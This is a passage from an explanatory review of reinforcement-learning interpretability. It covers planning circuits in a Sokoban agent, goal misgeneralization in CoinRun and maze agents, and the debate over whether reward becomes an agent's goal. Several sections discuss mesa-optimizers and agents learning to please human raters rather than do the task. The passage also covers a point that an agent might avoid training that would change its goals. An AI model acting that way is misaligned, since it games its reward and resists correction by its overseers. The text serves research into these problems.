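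The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes that used a whole layer to predict the agent's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network's plan represents where things will go but does not clearly record when.

### A path that grows from both ends

Bush and colleagues drew an arrow on every square where a probe detected a future push, which let them watch the plan change from tick to tick. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at once.

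This resembles bidirectional search, which looks for a route from the start and the goal at the same time. It suits this network because information spreads only a short distance at each tick. If each end of a route can grow by one square per update, a ten-square route takes ten updates to build from one end but only five from both.

The plans also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the network first marked a short route that pushed a box down into a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make plans easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

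In a more systematic test, the agent had to stand still for its first five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves became more accurate over these ticks, although the board had not changed.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. For each value of a property, a probe learns 32 weights, one for each number it reads. These weights can also serve as a direction in the network's activity. The researchers added the direction for "never" to the activity at the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the activity at the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

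They did this separately for routes the agent walks and routes along which it pushes a box, with 200 levels for each. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route, learned direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, learned direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
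| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked too, and their success at changing the agent's route varied widely. But the learned directions did much better at every layer, and random damage would rarely make the agent complete the level by the particular route the test required. This is stronger causal evidence than the earlier studies provide for flags, doors or maps, because the researchers predicted a whole course of behaviour from their change to the network.

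The researchers also used the same directions to improve the agent's play. They designed levels in which one box starts next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the first box onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. The agent solved none of 200 such levels by default, but it solved most of them when it had to wait before moving. Adding a direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve levels without waiting.

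### Why waiting helps

The agent began to benefit from waiting during the same part of training in which its plans appeared. At each of 50 early checkpoints, Bush and colleagues counted how many more medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had to wait for five steps. This number rose as the two properties became easier to read. Because many abilities improve together early in training, the correlation alone would be weak evidence that the agent used the plans, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

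Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own network of the same design, with a higher penalty of 0.1 per step. Waiting six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. On levels where placing the first box too soon could ruin the solution, the network normally pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early, and the wait prevented this.

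The agent also seems to have learned to walk in small loops to give itself more time to compute. It often did this before pushing anything, and its plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. When the researchers trained an agent with a smaller penalty for standing still, it replaced some of the walking with standing, but the total number of steps spent looping or standing stayed the same.

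The reward can explain how training produced this habit. A delay of six steps reduces the total reward by 0.6. Ignoring discounting and the rewards for single boxes, the delay still increases the expected total if it raises the chance of the final reward of 10 by more than 6 percentage points.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested plans on levels much harder than the hand-built ones. A probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the direction of a planned push changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously making the puzzle unsolvable, the rate rose to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own planned steps worked less often, with rates of 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures.

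The success rates of over 90% for the agent's route in Bush and colleagues' experiment seem to conflict with this, but the boxes in those levels were all in another part of the board, so the route was a separate choice. In an ordinary level, where the agent walks depends mostly on which box it needs to push next.

### How weights extend a path

In 2024 the team found no sign that the network compared several plans and chose the best, though they had low confidence in this result. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism in the same network that does something similar. They examined the network's weights directly and did not need probes to read the plan.

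Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square, giving 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and classified 59 as path channels. One path channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Others represent pushes in other directions or the agent's own steps, and some represent moves that come much later, when a second box will cross a square that the first has already left.

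A simplified example shows how a path grows. In a row of squares, a box is on square 2 and the target is on square 6. The network first activates the "push right" channel at square 2, where the box is, and at square 5, where a push would move it onto the target. One set of weights copies activity one square to the right, from square 2 to square 3, because a push from square 2 puts the box on square 3, where the agent can push it again. Another set copies activity one square to the left, from square 5 to square 4. After one update, squares 2 to 5 are active and the path is complete. Other weights let a path turn a corner.

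Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The weights that extend paths also carry this activity back along a path that leads to an obstacle, removing the path step by step. If two directions remain possible at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

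Two experiments support this account of what the channels do. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 random path channels, to match the number of other channels, still reduced the rate by 41.3%. The researchers also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let the network maintain longer paths and solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks.

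Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using the probe in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict a concept well and still be a poor tool for changing it.

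The path-extending weights encode part of Sokoban's rules, because they represent where a push will move a box. The network needed this information to choose good moves, even though training never required it to predict the next board.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI alignment for a trained system that pursues its own objective through internal reasoning. That objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. They interpret the strength of a path's activity as the network's estimate of how good the path is. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the path's activity doesn't record its length. The network usually prefers short routes only because they connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This mismatch with the reward is harmless in ordinary puzzles. Whether path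 strength counts as an objective depends on how broadly one uses the word, but the evidence for the planning mechanism is the same either way.

### Planning in other networks

The DRC design suits Sokoban well because its memory has a place for each square. Bush and colleagues also tested a more ordinary network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Its plan for the boxes became clearer over roughly the first ten blocks and its plan for the agent's steps over the first sixteen, as if the network planned where the boxes should go before planning how to reach them. Interventions redirected this agent too, but they had to be four times as large.

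The evidence for learned plans in a simplified version of Pac-Man is only preliminary. Probes could decode which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps, but not its whole route. This makes sense because ghosts chase the agent, so long plans soon become useless.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), recurrent agents searched for food and water in large worlds where they could see only their immediate surroundings. They first explored widely, then returned by direct routes to food they had found earlier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested whether the agents' past and future positions could be decoded from their hidden states. But the agents received reward at every step for staying healthy, and some also trained to predict their own position, which helped them in large worlds. The evidence comes from behaviour and decoding, and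 the study did not intervene on the plan.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether a team of AI research agents could rediscover Bush and colleagues' findings. They gave the agents the trained network and the original research question, but not the results or web access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did well at finding properties that can be read from the network but worse at using those properties to change its behaviour, and they never found that plans grow from both ends. The agents' language models may have been trained on the original paper, but other research systems using the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

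### What an actor and a critic need

In the Sokoban network, the actor and the critic share all the recurrent layers, so either could have caused the plan to form. The plan gives the actor its next move, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic estimates the return by counting the squares on the planned paths. In other tasks, such as Anderson's pole balancing, actors and critics need quite different features.

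*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) defines the best features for a network as those that let it do its job as well as any others would, while distinguishing as few situations as possible.

They illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. A correct decision earns more than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting. The actor only has to tell good parts from defective ones. The critic has to know how many parts are left, since three remaining parts are worth 3 and two are worth 2. It doesn't need to know whether a part is defective, because the best policy earns 1 for either kind.

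The critic's features encode how many parts are left but not whether the current one is defective, so an actor with only those features would do best to reject every part, because that keeps the episode going. A critic with only the actor's features could not distinguish a long line from a short one. If the two share a small network, it may be too small to represent both sets of features.

Garcin and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They used PPO to train agents whose actor and critic either shared a network or had separate ones, and estimated how much information the features carried about four things. The table shows how the information in each separate network differed from the information in the shared one.

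| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes fit the assembly-line example. The number of parts left falls by one at each step, so a critic's features link one moment to the next. Whether the current part is defective doesn't help predict the next part, so an actor's features need no such link. The number of parts also helps identify the level. An actor that relies on such clues may memorise its training levels. Garcin and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between an actor's performance on training levels and on new ones, and this limit shrinks as the actor's features contain less information about the level.

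Surprisingly, the actor's information about the return increased by 37%. The agents' observations became more informative about the return, while the share of this information that the actor extracted hardly changed. A critic can alter an actor's features even when the two networks share no weights, because the critic's predictions affect which actions the actor learns, and therefore which observations both networks receive next.

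Separate networks also performed better than a shared network, even one with four times as many weights. But other methods in the study improved performance by training the actor's features to predict the return, provided they used large and varied batches of experience.

### Changing one thing in a Crafter scene

An actor and a critic can learn different things, so findings about one may not hold for the other. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined only the critic. They trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters while keeping itself fed and rested.

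The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that it completes any of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. It also receives 0.1 for each unit of health it recovers and −0.1 for each unit it loses. These rewards are much less sparse than a single reward at the end. Collecting a diamond, for example, has its own reward, so the critic learns directly to predict that reward.

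The researchers took scenes from 10,000 episodes, changed one or two things in each, and compared the critic's predictions. They first found that the critic uses the agent's inventory to estimate how much reward is left. The agent has no memory to keep track of which achievements it has completed, but an inventory full of tools is a good clue. The researchers swapped the inventories of an early and a late scene from the same episode. In 89.1% of pairs, the predictions for both scenes were lower with the late inventory than with the early one.

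The researchers then tested whether the critic had learned the rules for collecting things. Only an agent with an iron pickaxe can collect a diamond. They took scenes in which the agent was about to collect one and made versions without the diamond, without the pickaxe, and without either. The critic passed if it gave its highest prediction to the scene with both. Ranking the four scenes at random would pass a quarter of the time. The test for iron was the same, but with a stone pickaxe. The test for plants, which the agent can eat only when they are ripe, compared two scenes, so random ranking would pass half the time.

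| Scene that should rank highest | Scenes compared | Random ranking | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | 4 | 25% | 95.6% (3,330 of 3,483) |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | 4 | 25% | 87.7% (5,757 of 6,567) |
| Ripe plant | 2 | 50% | 99.3% (1,870 of 1,883) |

A critic could beat random ranking without learning that a diamond requires a pickaxe. If a diamond always added 0.5 to its prediction and a pickaxe always added 0.2, it would rank the scene with both highest. The inventory finding makes this less likely. If a pickaxe usually lowers the prediction by 0.2, a critic that adds the two effects separately would rank the diamond without a pickaxe highest and fail the test. The result is therefore good evidence that the critic combines the two facts, but the success rate doesn't show how often the pickaxe alone lowered the prediction in these scenes.

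The plant test has the highest score but is the easiest to pass. A critic only has to associate the picture of a ripe plant with reward, without combining it with anything else.

Another test directly measured how much visible water added to the prediction at different levels of health and thirst. Water should add most when the agent is both unhealthy and thirsty, and it did in 82.3% of scenes. The figure for food was 83.2%. Random predictions would pass slightly less than a quarter of the time.

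The inventory clue could also outweigh a rule. An agent needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, but the critic typically predicted less future reward for a scene with stone and the pickaxe than for one with stone alone. Stone is so common that being able to collect it adds little, while the pickaxe suggests that the agent has already earned several rewards.

All of these tests changed the critic's input and measured its output. They don't show which hidden units represent "collectable diamond", whether any single unit does, or whether the actor has a similar feature. The results also come from one training run. In that run, the critic's rankings became more accurate as the agent began to succeed at the relevant achievement, as one would expect if the critic learned the rule from the reward.

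### An exit through lava

In 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. The share was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the others. Some of these deaths may have been accidents, but the reward also encouraged walking into lava. Doing so ends the episode without a penalty, whereas an agent that starves loses 0.1 reward for each unit of health it loses before dying.

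Recovering lost health doesn't fully make up for losing it, because the recovery comes later. With the discount factor of 0.99, an agent that loses one unit now and recovers it 20 steps later gets

−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.018

Once the agent has few achievements left to earn, its expected return from staying alive can therefore fall below zero, while the return from entering lava is exactly zero. The critic's predictions fit this explanation, as they were negative in 71.8% of cases just before the agent entered lava. Food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2% of cases, so the agent was close to losing health, although it still had full health in 57.2%. Discounting is enough to account for this behaviour, which Naderi and colleagues compare to human depression and suicide.

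They then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. This agent stopped walking into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate ripe plants, the two hardest achievements, considerably more often. An agent that stays alive longer has more time to find a diamond and to wait for a plant to ripen. Some of the improvement may also come from a difference in training schedules. The second agent finished its schedule of 10 billion steps, while the researchers took the first agent from an early point in a schedule ten times as long, when the updates to its weights were still larger.

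## Coins and cheese: rewards that fit more than one concept

The Crafter agent walked into lava because its reward made this worthwhile, and it stopped when the reward was changed. A network can also learn the wrong concept from a reward without this flaw, if two features of the world always occur together during training.

The reward fit more than one concept in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level, and in a maze game in which the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Researchers have looked inside networks trained on each game, so the games are useful for testing theories about what networks learn from reward.

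### Objects inside a CoinRun network

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and runs and jumps to a coin at the right end, avoiding enemies, lava and circular saws. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the layout of each level at random.

In 2020, researchers trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The network received one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and had no memory, but it failed about one level in 200. To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers estimated how much each part of a hidden layer's activity raised or lowered the critic's prediction. They also combined the layer's channels into a smaller set of features. In the third of five convolutional layers, these features responded to coins, saws, enemies, the ends of platforms and left-facing walls.

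The researchers tested the saw feature by editing the network's weights to remove the feature's effect. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. This is good evidence that the network used the feature. The network also had other ways of detecting saws, since the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them when the researchers made them invisible.

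They then trained networks on different numbers of levels. Two researchers judged how readable each network's features were, meaning how consistently each feature picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the critic made sense. The table shows the average results for two networks of each kind.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
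| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to form only when training is varied enough. A network trained on 100,000 levels needs features that work on any level, but one trained on 100 can memorise them. One such network seemed to track its progress using irrelevant background objects. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven", partly because judgements of readability were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

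The random layouts varied the positions of saws, enemies and platforms, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Training on varied levels can therefore produce a readable coin feature without favoring the coin over the end of the level as the network's goal.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. Falling into lava would instead have been a failure of capability.

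Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often agents collected the moved coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

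The script moved right, with or without a jump, and ignored everything on the screen. It still touched the coin in more than half the levels because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from its skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped against the final wall until time ran out, with the coin in view behind it.

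ACE is a proprietary method from Aligned AI, where Armstrong worked, so its developers had an interest in the result. It compared images from the training levels with images from 50 new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person then chose between them by looking at two images. That choice provided one bit of information that none of the training rewards contained.

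More varied training can provide the same information. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper that replicated the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level, while agents trained only with coins at the very end usually ignored a coin in the middle.

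Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic by comparing its predictions with and without a coin in view, using 950 images from different stages of levels. The predictions were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

The actor had learned something different. When the researchers let the agent pass through the final wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or turned back. "Near the end wall" describes the critic's concept better, and "move right" describes the actor's behaviour. Both fit the reward in every training level.

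A network can represent coins without giving them much weight, so the coin's lack of effect is compatible with the coin feature that the 2020 researchers found. They also studied a different network and a slightly different version of the game. In one of their examples, the network falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown shape, and the critic's prediction rose from 95% to 98%. The shape was next to a wall, so even this small increase may have depended partly on the wall.

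### How two features divide a reward

A small example shows why the coin can lose to the wall. Let W be 1 when the end wall is in view and C be 1 when the coin is in view. In training, both are 1 at the end of the level and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the coin is harder to pick out, so the earlier layers pass on a signal of only half the strength for it. The critic's prediction is

v = aW + b(0.5C)

where a and b start at 0. If the reward at the end is 1, the error is 1 − v. Each weight changes in proportion to this error and to the strength of its own signal, so b always grows half as fast as a. Training stops when a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, because the prediction is then 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. The wall contributes 0.8 and the coin only 0.2.

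The reward didn't require this division, since any weights for which a + 0.5b = 1 would predict it perfectly, including weights that ignore the wall. The faster feature accounts for most of the prediction because the error disappears before the slower one can catch up. In a network with hidden layers, the faster feature's lead probably grows, because a hidden unit learns faster once it has more influence on the output.

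If the coin appears alone in the middle of a level, the critic predicts 0.2 and the reward is 1. The error of 0.8 changes only the coin's weight. A wall without a coin produces an error of −0.8, which changes only the wall's weight. But the next ordinary level can partly undo these changes, because the prediction there may be too low and most of the correction raises the wall's weight again. The network learns to rely on just the coin only if levels that separate the two features are common enough or training lasts long enough.

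Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that a similar rule predicts how trained agents behave. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

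In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises these values until the goal object reaches a target. If the two features don't affect each other and start at zero, the share of the value that goes to the first is

s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ measure how readily the network learns to value each feature. With strengths of 1 and 0.5, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the example of the wall and the coin. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another.

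It is hard to predict which feature will be easier to learn. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. We can calculate from their fitted numbers that training on a red cross puts about two-thirds of the value on the shape, while training on a red diamond puts 56% on the colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, in 89% of 102 trials.

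An agent can also learn to pursue a feature because it encounters that feature more often than the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

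### How much variety is enough?

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to fix the problem, but the percentage needed varies between games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough.

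Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal when exceptions are rare. Suppose the return in each level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so it loses at most 0.01 on average across all levels. If training stops when the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this agent, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

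They propose training on levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, is largest. For an agent that always goes to the corner, these are the levels with the cheese elsewhere, so a method that selects for regret will find them and use them more often. All the regret-based methods they tested in the corner maze worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals. The best one worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did, but it needed a program that calculated the best possible return exactly.

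When the same method had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. Regret-based training also can't select a kind of level that never occurs, unless it can edit levels to create it. It requires a correct reward in the unusual levels, which designers may not have thought about.

### Finding the cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so heading for that corner first was always right, though the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there.

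The researchers tested the agent with the cheese elsewhere, in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and often headed for the corner in the rest. Two similar agents, one trained with the cheese in the top-right square and the other with it in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, did not go after cheese far from the corner. A little variation in the cheese's position seems to have been enough for the network to learn to pursue it separately from the corner.

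The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the point where the routes split. Using three such distances, Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which seemed to matter even after they accounted for the number of steps. An ideal agent would consider only the steps, because it can't walk through walls.

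A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers looked at the channels' activity in different mazes and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced their activity with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, along with some other information that affects behaviour.

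They then edited the channels directly. The layer has 32,768 numbers, and setting just one of them, in channel 55, to 5.5 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go towards the place in the maze that matched the number's position in the channel.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and tried to direct the agent to each open square. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route. For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this is the cube root of their product, 0.36, or about 0.71. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

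These figures are closer to the chance of a correct move than to the chance of reaching the square. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-move route without a mistake 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time if the probability were 0.695. It could still arrive after a detour, which this measure doesn't count. The agent was hardest to direct to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

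Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. Their edits also left the attraction to the corner mostly unexplained. They recorded how the layer's activity changed when they opened a path to the extreme top-right square. Adding this change to the activity in other situations made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so.

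The effect of the cheese was lopsided in the opposite way. Subtracting the change in activity that the cheese caused made the agent largely ignore the cheese, usually as if it were hidden, but adding an extra copy of the change did not make the agent pursue cheese more. Applying the cheese subtraction and the corner addition together produced both effects, which suggests that the two attractions are at least partly separate.

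### Does the reward become the goal?

In both games, the agent pursued something that had come with reward in training. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had argued in 2022 that we should generally expect this. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, and rewards it by pressing a button. A reward optimizer would press the button itself if it could. Turner thinks the robot is more likely to learn to care about putting rubbish away.

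The argument depends on how REINFORCE uses reward, which multiplies the change in each weight but need not be an input to the network. If the robot sees rubbish, grabs it and gets a reward, training strengthens the computation that led from seeing rubbish to grabbing it. Training would also strengthen a thought about reward, but only if the network had one and it contributed to the action. If the robot never presses the button during training, no update directly reinforces pressing it.

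One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one, training also selects for reaching red objects. In 2023 Turner limited the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO that learn a policy without a model of the environment. Turner also allows that a capable agent may come to care about reward as a weaker, secondary goal.

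Shard theory extends this idea. According to the overview *Shard Theory*, reward builds many separate circuits, called shards, each of which influences behaviour in situations where it has previously led to reward. A baby who tastes a red lollipop may develop a circuit for reaching towards red discs, and later circuits for getting adults to bring them. The theory predicts that simple agents will learn many stand-ins for reward. In more capable agents, shards would compete and bargain, as when someone avoids bars to keep a drinking habit from taking over.

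The overview acknowledges weaknesses in the theory, such as its lack of a good explanation for why people get better at learning from old mistakes as they grow older. It also says that the programme's attempt to explain how values form will probably fail.

Critics focus on increasingly capable networks. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Turner's essay that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour that policy over time. Christiano also considers human behaviour weak evidence for Turner's view, because the brain does much more than search for policies that get high reward.

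Other critics make the point in terms of weights. Suppose F is the network's own estimate that an action will bring reward, and the weight c sets how much F affects the actor's choice. If F is accurate, raising c raises the expected reward, so the gradient will raise c. For a choice between two actions, REINFORCE treats F like any other input, so the average change in c is

η p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)F

where p is now the probability of the better action and R₁ − R₀ is its advantage in reward.

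The formula also shows why Turner and others are not convinced. If the network doesn't compute F, then F and the gradient for c are both effectively zero. If simpler habits already make the agent choose the better action 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when it chooses at random, so the gradient for c is about 25 times smaller. As with the coin, there may be little error left to correct by the time a feature becomes useful.

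This reply depends on the simpler habits earning nearly all the available reward. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that an AI trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out which action would get the highest rating. These small gains would keep producing a gradient towards pleasing the rater rather than doing the task.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains might inform AI safety, considers a different kind of system, with a world model that learns by predicting observations and an actor and critic that learn from temporal-difference errors. Most of its concepts come from prediction, and the critic attaches value to them. If completing the task and getting the reward have always coincided, the agent may come to want either or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that already wants to complete the task and understands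 how its training works might also avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes therefore claims only that the agent will not necessarily try to maximise reward, which is a weaker claim than Turner's. He conjectures that the human brain works roughly like this system.

### Testing the theories on the agents

The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall fits Turner's account well. The actor learned to go right because this led towards high reward predictions from the critic, and it kept going right when those predictions fell. If it had been aiming for the reward the critic predicted, it would have stayed by the wall.

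The result is still a limited test, because an agent that wanted reward but assumed it always lay further to the right would have behaved the same way. The agent also had no memory and received only images as input, not reward, so it had little chance to form a concept of reward separate from coins and walls. The critic network did predict the return from the current position, but that prediction doesn't show the actor which move will earn it. The critics' argument applies to networks that have a separate concept of reward, and the maze agent probably lacked one too.

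The maze agent provides some support for shard theory, since it pursued both the cheese and the corner, and distances predicted which one it would choose. But the theory predicts far more than two attractions. A single score that adds up the pull of each place and shrinks with distance could produce the same behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show the two attractions bargaining with each other.

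Brown and Young's results support the idea that old goals persist. When they trained some agents on one object and then on another, features of the first object kept much of their value, even when the second object didn't share them. Features that both objects shared became stronger and hindered the learning of new features.

Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross, with all features equally easy to learn and a target value of 1. By their formula, "red" and "diamond" are each worth 0.5 after the first stage. A red cross starts the second stage at 0.5, and "red" and "cross" split the remaining 0.5 equally. "Red" ends at 0.75 and "cross" at 0.25, half of what "cross" would have been worth without the earlier training. "Diamond" stays at 0.5.

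A version of the model that used only the last stage of training predicted the preferred object correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the full model. The earlier stages therefore matter, although a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 87.1%. Each agent was trained once, with a single random seed. In many of the second-stage mazes, the new goal was also the only object, so keeping the old preference didn't reduce the agent's reward. This explains why gradient updates didn't remove the preference, but it doesn't show that an old goal would survive if it reduced the reward.

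The same agents seem less dependent on context than shard theory might suggest. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted 89.7% of held-out choices, excluding near-ties. Each agent therefore ranked the objects fairly consistently, at least across mazes that differed little except in their walls and objects.

Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues help show how far the critics' argument goes. When enough training levels placed the cheese away from the corner, agents learned to pursue the cheese, so the gradient can replace a stand-in with the feature that earns more reward. But when only 1% of levels did this, ordinary training produced agents that still went to the corner, even though pursuing the cheese would have earned more. The gradient towards a better goal can therefore be too weak to change what an agent pursues. By the same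 reasoning, whether an agent comes to aim at reward itself should depend on how often, and by how much, that aim earns more than doing the task.

None of these agents had a separately trained world model, so they are not a direct test of Byrnes's account. One test would be to train a world model on mazes with cheese in every position, then give reward only for cheese in the corner. The network would have separate concepts of "cheese" and "corner" before it received any reward. But the reward would fit both equally well, so having separate concepts would not by itself determine which one the critic came to value.

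Language models are better for testing whether reward becomes a goal. They learn about rewards, tests and graders from text before reinforcement learning, and researchers have found directions in their activity that relate to reward, so F need not start at zero.

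## Language models rewarded for correct answers

The game and maze networks began with random weights, so the concepts they used had to form during training. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. By the end of that stage, it has features for things like numbers, arguments and mistakes. If researchers then reward it for correct answers, it could form new concepts or change when it uses the ones it has.

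### A group of answers replaces the critic

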